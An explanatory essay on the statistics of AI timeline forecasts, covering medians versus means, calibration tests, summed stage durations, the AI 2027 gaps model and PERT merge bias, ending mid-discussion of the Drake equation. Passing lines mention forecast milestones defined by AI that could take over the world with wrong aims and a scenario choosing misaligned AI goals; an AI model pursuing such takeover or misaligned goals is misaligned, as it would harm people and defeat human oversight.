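# Why a median timeline is not a calibrated forecast: combining trends and expert views whose errors are correlated

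## What a median date says, and what calibration requires

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a defined level of ability. That level is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. Forecasters define AGI differently, and the choice of definition can shift the date by years. Researchers, survey panels and forecasting platforms publish timelines, and people use them to plan policy, research and careers. Many forecasters add up the time needed for each stage between present systems and AGI, extend several trend lines, or combine the views of a panel, and then publish the result as one median year. How far anyone should trust that year depends on how the forecaster combined the uncertainties of the parts.

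### From a curve to a single year

A full timeline is a probability distribution over dates. If T is the date the event happens, the cumulative curve F(t) = P(T ≤ t) gives the chance that it has happened by date t. The curve never falls, and it levels off at 1 − q, where q is the chance that the event never happens. If a forecaster thinks there is a 5% chance that nobody ever builds AGI, their curve levels off at 95%.

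A quantile is the date at which the curve reaches a given probability, so the curve reaches 10% at the 10% quantile and 50% at the median. The 80% interval runs from the 10% quantile to the 90% quantile, which leaves a 10% chance that the event comes earlier and a 10% chance that it comes later or not at all. The mode is the most likely year, where the curve rises fastest, and it may not be near the median.

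The mean date of AGI, the average of all possible dates weighted by their probabilities, is infinite or undefined once "never" has any probability, because of an earlier catastrophe, say, or a permanent ban. *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, a short note posted online, gives this as the reason "a two-year timeline" cannot be a mean, though newcomers often take it for one. Suppose a forecaster gives "never" a one-in-twenty chance and expects AGI in 2040 on average if it does arrive. If the year 3000 stands in for "never", the mean is 2088 (0.95 × 2040 + 0.05 × 3000). If the year 10,000 does, the mean is 2438, and nothing justifies choosing either year over a later one. One can instead average only over the cases in which AGI arrives, but this conditional mean leaves out the chance that it never does.

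The median avoids this problem because it depends only on when the cumulative probability reaches 50%, not on how late the late cases are. If "never" has more than a 50% chance, there is no median date. The prediction platforms Metaculus and Manifold and the research institute Epoch AI use the median when they state a metric. Usage is looser in conversation, and one reader of the note replied that they usually think of the mode, which tends to be earlier and so makes a timeline sound shorter.

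### One median, two forecasts

Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* and a leading figure among those who expect AGI soon, publishes his full probability distribution for the arrival of an AI system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord reproduced the distribution in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* in March 2026. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he put only a 27% chance on arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. The most likely year comes before the median because the first half of the probability falls within about five years, while the second half is spread over decades.

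Ord also divides the distribution by US presidential term: 28% for the term ending in January 2029, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that, and 24% for everything later. The median conveys little of this, as a comparison with an invented forecaster shows. That forecaster's dates follow a bell curve centred on December 2030, with a standard deviation of eighteen months.

| | Kokotajlo's curve, as of March 2026 | Invented curve with thin tails |
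|---|---|---|
| Most likely year | 2028 | 2030 |
| Median | 2030 | 2030 |
| 80% interval | 2027 to after 2050 | January 2029 to November 2032 |
| Chance by January 2029 | 28% | 10% |
| Chance by January 2033 | 63% | 92% |
| Chance by January 2037 | 76% | over 99.9% |

Kokotajlo's forecast and the invented one have the same median but imply different risks for someone planning a project. A project that pays off in January 2029 has a 28% chance of finishing too late under Kokotajlo's forecast and a 10% chance under the invented one. A project that needs until 2037 still has about a one in four chance of finishing in time under Kokotajlo's forecast, and practically none under the invented one.

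Conversely, people with similar curves can sound as if they disagree. In his Forethought essay, Ord attributes much of the dispute over timelines to people describing different parts of the same distribution. His own curve is for the arrival of AI that would double the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its aims were wrong. It has a median of 2038 and gives about a one-in-five chance of arrival within five years. Someone with that curve could accurately say either that the world could change completely within a few years or that the wait is more likely to be ten or twenty years.

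Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved since March, as they had often moved before. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which his group, AI Futures Project, wrote after several newspapers had compared an old mode with a new median, traces his median for AGI from about 2070 in 2018 (a rough reconstruction) to 2027 by the end of 2022, and then out to December 2030 in January 2026. By April his forecasts were moving earlier again. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone, which differs from the one on Ord's graph, is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported slightly shorter timelines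 again, and in November AI Futures Project (2026) published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The curve in the table therefore illustrates a shape but no longer shows what Kokotajlo believes.

### Calibration and sharpness

Calibration concerns whether a forecaster's probabilities can be trusted, and assessing it takes many forecasts. Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2004), in *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, call a method calibrated if events to which it assigns probability p occur with relative frequency p. If a calibrated forecaster has issued timelines for many different events, about 10% of the events should happen before their 10% quantiles, half before their medians and 90% before their 90% quantiles.

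The usual way to check all these quantiles at once is the probability integral transform (PIT). Once an event has happened, the PIT value is the probability the forecaster had given to the event happening by that date. If Kokotajlo's milestone arrived in January 2033, the PIT value of his March curve would be 0.63. Over many events, a calibrated forecaster's PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they cluster at both ends, the forecaster's intervals were too narrow, and if they cluster in the middle, the intervals were too wide. A cluster near 1 alone means that events keep arriving later than forecast. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026) note in *Hierarchies of Calibration* that when the values are evenly spread, every interval between two quantiles has its stated coverage, so 80% intervals contain 80% of outcomes.

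The PIT value needs a small adjustment when the outcome is "never", because the probability of "never" sits at a single point instead of being spread over dates. The standard method is to draw the value at random from the interval that probability covers. If a forecaster gave "never" a 20% chance and the event never happens, the value is a random number between 0.8 and 1. Nobody can observe "never", so a forecast question needs a closing date, such as 2100, and resolves as "never" if the event hasn't happened by then.

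A good forecaster's PIT values must be evenly spread, but an even spread does not prove that a forecaster is good. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) shows this with a simulation. In each of 10,000 rounds, the computer drew a number μ, which one can think of as the current state of the weather, from a standard bell curve. It then drew the outcome from a bell curve centred on μ with a standard deviation of 1. An ideal forecaster knew μ and forecast that second curve exactly. A "climatological" forecaster ignored μ and gave the same long-run distribution every time. A third forecaster assigned each round at random to one of three students. One student always centred the curve half a unit too high, another centred it half a unit too low, and the last made it too wide. The PIT values of all three forecasters were almost perfectly even.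 The climatological forecaster was calibrated, but its intervals were about 41% wider than necessary. The students' errors cancelled almost completely when their rounds were pooled.

The first two cases differ in sharpness, which is how concentrated a forecast is and can be computed without knowing any outcome. Gneiting and colleagues recommend the sharpest forecast among those that are calibrated. Calibration comes first because anyone can narrow an interval by claiming more certainty. The thin-tailed curve in the table is far sharper than Kokotajlo's, but this counts in its favour only if its intervals contain as many events as their stated probabilities imply.

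The PIT test is one of the weaker tests of calibration, and stricter definitions guard against errors that cancel. Quantile calibration, for example, requires that about 10% of outcomes fall below a given value across the occasions when a forecaster names that value as the 10% quantile. The strictest, auto-calibration, requires that outcomes follow a forecast distribution whenever the forecaster issues it. Resin and colleagues consider this very difficult, if not impossible, to check when the forecast is of a quantity such as a date.

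Even this weaker test does not work for AGI. Under any one definition, AGI arrives only once, so each forecaster gets a single PIT value, and a calibrated forecaster can get any value between 0 and 1. If Kokotajlo's milestone arrives in January 2029, his March curve gets a value of 0.28 and the invented curve gets 0.10, but neither value shows that the curve is miscalibrated. Repeated forecasts of the same event do not help, because a single arrival date resolves them all. This applies to the fifteen dated medians that the AI Futures Project lists for Kokotajlo between 2018 and January 2026.

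A single event can still count heavily against a forecast. The invented forecaster gave less than one chance in ten thousand to the region that includes 2040, so few people would go on trusting that curve if arrival came then. Kokotajlo's forecast would have done much better, but one event only lets us compare the two forecasts, and his could still be too wide or too narrow. Testing calibration requires scoring a forecaster on many separate questions that resolve sooner. Todd (2026) did this in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, covering eighteen months in which most groups had expected slower progress. One then has to assume that short-range performance carries over to long range.

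The tails are the hardest part of a forecast to check. Over twenty independent questions, a calibrated forecaster should see two events come before the 10% quantile on average, but the chance of seeing none is 0.9 to the power of 20, or 12%, so seeing none proves little about calibration. The median is easier to check, but checking it doesn't test the tails. If wide curves like Kokotajlo's are accurate over a long series of questions, and the invented forecaster gives the same medians with thin tails, half of the events will still come before the median. A record of only whether each event came before or after the median would therefore show no error. Yet only about 35% of the events will fall within the forecaster's 80% intervals, with some 28% too early and 37% too late.

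### Medians with a condition attached

Some published medians apply only if something else is true. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the April and May round of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the institute's regular survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The forecast is for when more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists, which could be some time after the system appears.

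The panel's median expert gave an 80% chance that this happens before 2100. Assuming it does, the median answer for the year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their conditional median was 2047.

For one person who held both numbers, the chance of AGI by 2050 would be 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, so "experts expect AGI by 2050" would misstate the result. The same multiplication gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. The unconditional median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%, therefore lies between 2050 and 2065. It is the date at which the conditional curve reaches 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%, which a straight line between the two published points puts at about 2057. This person's 80% interval would have no upper end in this century, because the conditional curve would have to reach 0.9 / 0.8, which is more than 100%.

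That person may not exist, because the 80% and the 2050 are median answers to separate questions and may have come from different experts. Suppose one expert on a panel of three gives a 60% chance and a conditional median of 2040, another gives 80% and 2060, and the third gives 95% and 2050. The panel medians are 80% and 2050, but no expert gave both answers. The third expert's chance by 2050 is 47.5%, the second's is below 40%, and the first's could be anywhere between 30% and 60%, depending on the shape of that expert's probability curve. The panel's median chance by 2050 could therefore be above or below 40%, and one can't tell which from the two published medians. One would have to multiply out each expert's answers before taking a median, or ask each expert directly for the chance by 2050.

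Kokotajlo's group uses a different kind of condition. Since August 2026 its forecasts have assumed that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says that the group had not been clear about this before, and that some of its members had been assuming the opposite of what its supplementary materials implied. Here the multiplication gives only bounds, because a slowdown may delay the event without preventing it. If someone accepts a conditional median of 2030 and sees a 30% chance of a slowdown, the chance of the event by 2030 is at least 0.7 × 0.5 = 35%, and it reaches 50% only if the slowdown makes no difference by that date. The unconditional median is later than 2030 by an amount that depends on how long a slowdown would last, which the conditional forecast does not estimate.

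## Stages in sequence: why the medians do not add up

When a forecaster divides the way to AGI into stages, adding up the median durations gives too short a median for the whole if the durations are right-skewed, as they usually are. This is true even when every stage's median is right. For example, if each of five stages has an even chance of taking two years or less, the median for the whole is more than ten years.

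That shape is skewed to the right. A stage with a median of two years can finish at most two years early, but it can finish any number of years late. When such stages follow one another, the total exceeds the sum of the medians more often than not, because the time saved on the quick stages doesn't make up for the time lost on the slow ones. If the durations were independent and followed symmetrical bell curves, savings and losses would balance, and the median of the total would equal the sum of the medians.

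### Five stages of two years each

The exponential distribution lets us calculate the size of the error exactly. It describes a stage that has the same chance of finishing next month however long it has already lasted. If the median is two years, the chance that the stage is unfinished after t years is 2^(−t/2), which is a half after two years, a quarter after four and an eighth after six. One such stage in ten takes longer than 6.6 years. The mean is 2 / ln 2, or about 2.9 years.

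Suppose five of these stages follow one another and their durations are independent. If such stages continued indefinitely, they would finish at an average rate of 0.347 a year, or 3.47 in ten years. The number finished in ten years follows a Poisson distribution with that mean, so the chance of finishing at least five is 27%. Ten years is the sum of the five medians, but the median of the total is about 13.5 years, with an 80% interval from 7 to 23 years.

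| Number of stages | Sum of the medians | True median of the total | Chance of finishing within the sum of the medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 2 years | 50% |
| 2 | 4 years | 4.8 years | 40% |
| 5 | 10 years | 13.5 years | 27% |
| 10 | 20 years | 27.9 years | 16% |

The error grows with the number of stages, so a more detailed breakdown can make the added-up date worse. The proportional error has a limit, because the median of the total approaches its mean as stages are added, and for these stages the mean is 1.44 times the sum of the medians.

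Unlike medians, means always add, whatever the stages' distributions and however the stages depend on one another. Five means of 2.9 years add up to 14.4 years, which here is not far above the true median. But the sum of the means is not always close to the median. If the stages are more strongly skewed, the mean of the total can be far above its median, and it is still infinite if there is any chance that the event never happens.

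### When the stages run late together

The 13.5-year figure depends on the assumption that delays in different stages are independent. There is good reason to doubt this for AI development, since a shortage of chips or money would slow several stages at once. At the opposite extreme, all stages fall at the same quantile, so if the first takes as long as its 90% quantile, each of the others takes as long as its own 90% quantile.

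If a single random number U, uniform between 0 and 1, determines the length of every stage, each stage lasts as long as its own U-quantile. Every duration rises with U, so the total does too, and the total's quantile at any probability p is the sum of the stages' quantiles at p. The medians therefore add exactly, as do the 10% and 90% quantiles. For the five exponential stages, the correct median is now ten years, but the 80% interval runs from 1.5 to 33 years, compared with 7 to 23 when the stages are independent.

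Positive correlation therefore reduces the error from adding medians, but it widens the range of dates that the forecaster should report. Simulating positively correlated stages as independent gives a median that is too late and an interval that is too narrow. Adding the low ends of the stages' intervals to get a low end for the total, and the high ends to get a high end, implicitly assumes perfect dependence.

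### The gaps behind AI 2027

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which accompanied the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, is a good test case because it gives a median and an interval for each stage. Lifland and Jurkovic worked with professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch to estimate when a leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder". They define this as a system that does coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best engineer, and that the company could run as thirty copies per human research engineer using 5% of its computing power. The group replaced the model in December 2025, so its dates are outdated, but its structure still shows how stages combine.

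The "benchmarks and gaps" model starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks with automatic scoring. It first forecasts when AI systems will do about as well on RE-Bench as the best human would. Lifland's 80% interval for this ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The model then lists seven gaps between success on RE-Bench and a superhuman coder. Each gap ends at a milestone strictly harder than the one before, so the gaps come in sequence and none can be shorter than zero. The table below gives Lifland's estimates in months of progress at the 2024 pace, with a last column calculated here from his intervals.

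| Gap | What the system must newly handle | Median | 80% interval | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Coding projects that take people about a month | 18 | 2 to 144 | |
| Engineering complexity | Codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 | 0.5 to 18 | 8.0 |
| Feedback loops | Vague instructions and no ready-made tests | 6 | 0.8 to 45 | 20.7 |
| Parallel projects | Several projects that connect with one another | 1.4 | 0.5 to 4 | 2.0 |
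| Specialization | The exact projects that AI companies pursue | 1.7 | 0.5 to 6 | 2.8 |
| Cost and speed | Running enough copies, fast enough | 6.9 | 1 to 48 | 21.7 |
| Other gaps | Whatever the list has missed | 5.5 | 1 to 30 | 13.2 |

The seven medians sum to 42.5 months. The same column for Nikola Jurkovic sums to 32.6 months, and FutureSearch's to 74.6.

Lifland and Jurkovic simulated the total instead of adding the medians. The difference this makes is easier to see without the time-horizon gap, which is itself the output of a simulation. They gave each of the other six gaps a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the duration follows a bell curve. The median of a lognormal is the geometric mean of the two ends of its 80% interval. For cost and speed, that interval runs from 1 to 48 months, so the median is √(1 × 48), or 6.9 months. The mean is the median multiplied by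 exp(σ²/2), where σ, the standard deviation of that logarithm, is ln(upper end / lower end) / 2.563. For cost and speed, σ is 1.51, so the mean is more than three times the median.

The medians of these six gaps sum to 24.5 months and their means to about 68. The median of the total falls between these two sums, at a point that depends on how strongly the gaps are correlated.

If the stage durations are independent, there is no exact formula for the median of their sum. The Fenton-Wilkinson approximation, which replaces the sum with a single lognormal that has the same mean and variance, gives a median of roughly 38 months. It tends to underestimate the median when distributions are this wide, because a few very large values account for most of the variance. A rough numerical integration gives a median in the low to mid forties, with an 80% interval from about 17 to 130 months. Adding the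 six medians gives a total more than a year below either estimate.

If the six gaps always fall at the same quantile as one another, their quantiles add, and the median of the total is again 24.5 months. The 80% interval then runs from about 4 to 151 months. Even then, the mean of 68 months is a poor central estimate, because the total has about a 77% chance of being shorter.

The forecasters chose a correlation of 0.7 between the gaps, which lies between independence and perfect dependence, because they judged that if one of these abilities proves hard to achieve, the others probably will too. Each run of the simulation drew correlated values from bell curves, converted each value into a percentile, took the duration of each gap at its own percentile, and added the durations up. With that correlation, Fenton-Wilkinson gives a median of about 29 months for the six gaps, much nearer to the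 simple sum than to the result for independent gaps. The figure of 0.7 is a judgement, as are most of the model's inputs, and it has a large effect. Moving from independence to perfect dependence takes more than a year off the median of the six gaps and raises the chance of completing them all within 4 months from very small to nearly one in ten.

The model then converted months of progress at the 2024 pace into calendar months. In the model, AI systems sped up research as they crossed the gaps, until a superhuman coder made algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast, in Lifland's median estimate. But the model also halved the growth of computing power from 2029, on the view that companies could not keep raising their spending so quickly, and halved the human contribution to progress from about 2028. These slowdowns made late dates even later. Similarly, when a reader asked about uncertainty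 in the successor model, AI Futures Project said that the forecast spreads over more years on its late side partly because growth in computing power and human labour slows over time.

Lifland's simulated median for the superhuman coder was December 2028, with an 80% interval from December 2025 to after 2050. Jurkovic's median was 2027, and FutureSearch's was 2032.

The forecast combined the gaps correctly but contained a mistake elsewhere. In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic added a note about a coding error that overstated the speed of research between the present and the superhuman coder. In their example, progress that starts at 1.1 times the normal rate and ends at 8.5 times should have reached 1.87 times at the halfway point, but the code gave 3.06. The error moved the model's median by about nine months. Lifland had allowed for such errors, and for factors outside the models such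 as politics and the economy, by giving 2030 as his overall median.

### Running the model on its median inputs

Adding up stages is the simplest case of a wider problem. A forecasting model computes a date from several uncertain inputs, and setting every input to its median does not, in general, give the median date. In symbols, f(median X, median Y) need not equal the median of f(X, Y).

Using the median of every input sometimes does give the median date. This happens when a model has a single uncertain input and the date always gets later as that input increases, because half of the possible dates then lie on each side of the date for the median input, even if the relationship isn't linear. It also happens when a model multiplies independent lognormal inputs, because their logarithms are normally distributed and the medians of independent normal variables add. Most timeline models fit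 neither case.

The time-horizon gap set aside above is an example. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that the system completes at a stated success rate, here 80%. Lifland thought that a system at the top of RE-Bench would have a horizon of half an hour to 15 hours, that the next milestone needed a horizon of 8 to 1,000 hours, and that each doubling would take half a month to 18 months. The medians of these ranges are 2.7 hours, 89 hours and three months. Getting from 2.7 to 89 hours takes about five doublings, so the median inputs give 15 months if the doubling time stays constant, or about 12 months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Lifland's simulation gave a median of 18 months. Some of that difference may come from how the program handled extreme cases, but nobody could have calculated the 18 months from the median inputs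 alone.

Using medians causes another problem when an input is a choice between alternatives. Lifland gave a 45% chance that doubling times would stay constant, a 45% chance that they would keep shrinking, and a 10% chance that they would lengthen. If these are ranked from slowest to fastest progress, the median is a constant doubling time. A run on median inputs therefore leaves out shrinking doubling times, even though he thought them as likely as constant ones.

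The effect on the date can be large. Alongside "benchmarks and gaps", Lifland and Jurkovic published a simpler model that extended the trend in time horizons, as measured by the research organisation METR, until the horizon was long enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland's 80% interval for the required horizon ran from one month of work to 1,200 years, and his simulated median for the arrival date was August 2027. With the numerical inputs set to their medians, the same model gives January 2027 if time horizons grow at an accelerating rate and September 2028 if they grow at a constant one. Neither date matches the simulated median, which falls seven months after the first and thirteen months before the second.

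AI Futures Project now lists these quantities separately in its table of past and present forecasts, which gives each milestone's most likely year, median arrival date and "arrival date with median parameters". The group warns that the last of these sometimes differs significantly from the median of the simulations. The median-parameters column is blank for the forecasters' overall views, because those include adjustments by judgement and so have no set of inputs to put at their medians. Several of the newspapers that the group corrected had used the median-parameters date as the new date.

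A run on median inputs is useful because it produces one trajectory that a reader can follow from year to year, and because it lets the modeller change a single assumption and see how the date changes. The group used such runs to find out why its December 2025 model differed from the older trend model. The new model's run reached a superhuman coder in December 2031. That was almost five years later than the old model's run with accelerating growth, but only three and a quarter years later than its run with constant growth. The size of the revision therefore depended on the old model's growth assumption, a choice that a simulation would have averaged over.

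### Stories made of likely steps

Forecasters also write scenarios, which describe one course of events in detail. An author who repeatedly writes down the most likely next event will produce a story in which each step is plausible. A commenter on an online forum, who understood *AI 2027* to have been written this way, objected that the method makes events in a scenario happen too early. Some steps will go faster than the author's best guess and some slower, but the slow ones can add far more time than the fast ones can save.

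The objection is a stronger form of the argument about medians, because the most likely duration in a right-skewed distribution is shorter than the median. In the extreme case of exponential stages, the most likely duration of each stage is zero, so a story made of the most likely durations would finish all five stages immediately. The most likely total, if the stages are independent, is 11.5 years. The effect is almost as strong for Lifland's six lognormal gaps. Their most likely durations are all under a month and add up to about 4 months, while their medians add up to 24.5 months. The total has less than a one-in-ten chance of being as short as 4 months even if the gaps are perfectly correlated, and far less if they are independent.

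The problem extends beyond durations. Another commenter imagined an image in which each pixel has a 51% chance of being black and a 49% chance of being white. The single most likely image is completely black, yet practically every image made this way is nearly half white. Similarly, a story that follows the most likely outcome at every step can be the most probable story and still not resemble any future its author expects.

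Lifland replied that by "mode" he had meant only the most likely year for a superhuman coder to arrive. He thought the word had no clear meaning for most of the other choices in the scenario, because the likeliest option depends on how one divides up the options. His example was the goals of future AI systems. If one divides the possible bad goals finely enough, each becomes less likely than "well aligned", even for a forecaster who thinks misalignment more likely overall. The team had therefore chosen between alignment and misalignment first, then picked one of the likelier bad goals. For the other choices, they had combined what felt most likely at each point with a deliberate effort to keep the story from becoming too uneventful.

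He explained the last point with numbers in AXRP's *50* (2026), an interview on a podcast about AI risk. If something "super crazy" has a 3% chance of happening each month, an author who always chooses the most likely course will leave it out every month. But there is a 60% chance that it happens at least once in the thirty months from the middle of 2025 to the end of 2027. Lifland thought that the team had probably not corrected for this enough. He also understood why authors hesitate to include a surprise, because any particular one is very unlikely to happen in exactly that form, and critics will point that out.

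His reply answers the objection for the date in the title. The year 2027 was near the peak of the team's curves for the overall arrival date, not the sum of the most likely durations of each step. In Lifland's "benchmarks and gaps" simulation, 2027 was the most likely year, while the median was December 2028. But a scenario set at the peak of a right-skewed curve has more than half of the probability after it, so its writers should expect events to happen later than in the story. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said so at the time. Kokotajlo's median for the start of rapid AI self-improvement had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing, and they kept the earlier year because he still thought it the most likely and because changing it would have been a nuisance.

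In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that events were moving at about 70 to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*. At that rate, a development that the scenario places twenty months after its start would take between 22 and 29 months. A scenario made of likely steps would fall behind in this way, but so would one based on an overestimate of the pace of progress, and we can't tell from a single scenario which explanation is right.

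## When every condition must be met, or any one is enough

The stages in the last section followed one another, so their durations added up. When conditions instead develop in parallel, an event that needs all of them happens on the latest of their dates, and an event that needs only one happens on the earliest. A forecaster who looks only at the medians will put the event too early if it needs every condition and too late if it needs only one.

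If three independent stages each have an exponentially distributed duration with a median of two years, the median time to finish all three in sequence is 7.7 years. If they run side by side, the median is 4.6 years when all three must finish and eight months when any one is enough.

The definition of the event often determines whether every condition must be met or any one is enough. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so AGI in that sense arrives only when AI has mastered the last of them. A forecast of when the first AI company will reach a milestone is a forecast of the earliest date among several companies, because any one of them is enough.

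### Three conditions with a median of 2030

Suppose an event has three conditions, and each has a 50% chance of being met by 2030. If they are independent, the chance that all three are met by then is ½ × ½ × ½, or 12.5%. The chance that none is met is also 12.5%, so the chance that at least one is met is 87.5%. If the three are always either all met or all unmet, the chance of all three and the chance of at least one are both 50%.

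For anything in between, the forecaster has to say how the dates depend on one another. A common choice is normal dependence. It turns each date into a score on a standard bell curve, with the median date at zero and earlier dates below it, and gives each pair of scores a correlation ρ. The chance that two such scores are both negative is

p₂ = 1/4 + arcsin(ρ) / 2π.

This follows from geometry. The two scores can represent the position of a random point in a plane, measured along two directions. The point is equally likely to lie at any angle from the centre, and both scores are negative in a wedge with angle π/2 + arcsin ρ, out of a full circle of 2π.

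Let p₃ be the chance that all three scores are negative. The chance that at least one is negative is 3/2 − 3p₂ + p₃, by the usual rule of adding the single chances, subtracting the overlaps of pairs and adding back the triple overlap. But a bell curve is symmetrical, so the chance that none is negative is also p₃, and the chance of at least one must equal 1 − p₃. Setting the two expressions equal gives

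p₃ = 1/8 + (3/4π) arcsin ρ.

With a correlation of 0.5, arcsin ρ is π/6, so the second term is also 1/8 and the total is 25%. The last two columns of the table give the event's true median as a quantile of each condition's own curve.

| Correlation | All three by 2030 | At least one by 2030 | True median if all are needed | True median if one is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 87.5% | 79% quantile | 21% quantile |
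| 0.5 | 25% | 75% | 72% quantile | 28% quantile |
| 0.9 | 39% | 61% | 61% quantile | 39% quantile |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% quantile | 50% quantile |

Requiring every condition to be met delays the median more when the curves are wider. If each of three independent conditions had the thin-tailed curve invented in the first section, centred on December 2030, the median date for meeting all three would be March 2032, about fifteen months later. If each had the shape of Kokotajlo's curve from March 2026, which reaches only 76% by January 2037, the median would move from 2030 to after January 2037.

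When the correlation is exactly one half, the chance is simple to calculate because each condition's score behaves like its own random draw minus a draw that all the conditions share, rescaled. All three scores are negative only if the shared draw is the largest of the four, which has a one in four chance. By the same reasoning, ten conditions would have a one in eleven chance (9%) of all being met by their common median date, compared with one in 1,024 if they were independent.

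The correlation alone does not determine the chance that all three conditions are met by 2030. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a single cause sets all three dates and a 50% chance that they are independent. The scores again have a correlation of 0.5, but the chance that all three conditions are met by 2030 is now 31%. The direction of the error is more certain than its size, because whatever the dependence, the chance that all three are met by 2030 cannot be above 50%, and the chance that at least one is met cannot be below 50%. These limits hold for symmetrical curves too, unlike the error from adding the medians of stages.

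### Where parallel paths merge

Project planners met this problem in the late 1950s. The US Navy's Special Projects Office, working with Lockheed and the consultants Booz, Allen and Hamilton, developed the Program Evaluation and Review Technique (PERT) to manage the Polaris missile programme. The programme had 250 prime contractors and more than 9,000 subcontractors, according to *A Study and Analysis of the Stochastic Model and Assumptions* (Ellwein, 1966).

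PERT represents a project as a network of activities, some of which can run side by side while others have to wait for earlier ones to finish. Engineers estimate an optimistic, a most likely and a pessimistic duration for each activity. The planner calculates a mean from the three, giving the most likely duration four times the weight of each of the others, and takes a sixth of the range as the standard deviation. The planner then treats the means as certain, finds the longest path through the network (the critical path), and takes its length as the project's expected duration. To calculate the chance of meeting a deadline, the planner adds up the variances along that path and uses a bell curve with the expected duration as its mean and the total as its variance.

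Because PERT adds means, it avoids the error that comes from adding medians. It goes wrong where paths merge. An activity that needs the results of two paths can start only when the later one finishes, and the average of the later date is later than either path's own average, unless one path always finishes first. Clark (1961), in *The Greatest of a Finite Set of Random Variables*, supplied the formulas for dates that follow bell curves. If two paths have means μ₁ and μ₂, the mean of the later finish is

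μ₁Φ(α) + μ₂Φ(−α) + sφ(α), with α = (μ₁ − μ₂)/s,

where s is the standard deviation of the gap between the two dates, φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left. If the two means are equal, the formula reduces to their common mean plus s/√(2π), or about 0.4 times s.

Van Slyke (1963), in *Monte Carlo Methods and the PERT Problem*, gave results for parallel paths that each have a mean of 10 time units and a variance of 1. PERT estimates a mean completion time of 10 regardless of the number of paths. If the paths are independent, the true mean is 10.56 with two paths, 11.16 with five and 11.54 with ten. The error is proportionally larger for the chance of finishing by time 10. PERT would put this at 50%, but it is 25% with two paths and, as in the example of ten conditions, one in 1,024 with ten.

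A path adds much delay only if it has a good chance of finishing last. If one path has a mean of 10, a second with a mean of 9.5 adds 0.35 to the expected finish, while one with a mean of 8 adds only 0.05. The delay is also smaller when paths share activities, because a shared activity that runs late holds up both paths and leaves the gap between them unchanged. Van Slyke simulated two paths of five activities each, for which PERT gave 50. The average was 51.24 when the paths were separate and as little as 50.80 when they shared activities.

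Ellwein used Clark's method on a small network in which every activity had a mean duration of 1 and a variance of 1. The longest path had a mean of 3, and two others had a mean of 2. PERT gave an expected duration of 3.00 with a standard deviation of 1.73, and the corrected figures were 3.48 and 1.47. PERT's forecast was therefore both too early and too wide, since the latest of several dates usually varies less than any one of them. A project manager who checked only whether the interval was wide enough would have missed the error.

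A manager who relies on the critical path can also focus on the wrong work. Van Slyke simulated each network 10,000 times and counted how often each activity lay on the longest path. In one network, the activities on PERT's critical path were on the longest path in about 27% of the runs, while an activity outside PERT's critical path was on the longest path in 72%.

This matters more in some networks than in others. MacCrimmon and Ryavec (1964) analysed PERT's errors one by one in *An Analytical Study of the PERT Assumptions*. According to *Alternatives to PERT for stochastic network analysis* (Sullivan and Hayya, 1978), they found that the errors could reach 33% for the mean and 17% for the standard deviation in extreme cases, but would stay below 5 or 10% in more realistic ones. The error was also small in an example from an Air Force handbook, where PERT gave 66 time units and Van Slyke's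 simulation gave 67. But when he gave the durations uniform distributions, which put more weight on extreme values, PERT gave 72 and the simulation gave 77.6.

PERT's developers conceded that their expected times were always too small, as Ballesteros-Pérez notes in *M-PERT*. *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network* describes a project in which PERT made the chances of finishing on time look very good when they were very poor. According to the paper, the danger is greatest when a network has several parallel paths with similar means and large variances. AI timelines usually have large variances, so a forecast that follows one expected path to AGI can make the same error wherever one development has to wait for another.

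### Multiplying uncertain factors

Forecasters also multiply conditions together, as in an estimate of how many planets meet every requirement for a civilisation. The best-known example is the Drake equation for N, the number of civilisations in our galaxy that we could detect:

N = R* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L.

The factors are the yearly rate of star formation, the fraction of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets around each such star, the fraction of those on which life appears, the fraction of these on which intelligence develops, the fraction of intelligent civilisations that are detectable, and the number of years they stay detectable. Most people who use the equation enter a single best guess for each factor. The answer is often large, which makes it puzzling that we have detected no other civilisations. This is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico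 Fermi, who asked his colleagues in 1950 where everybody was.

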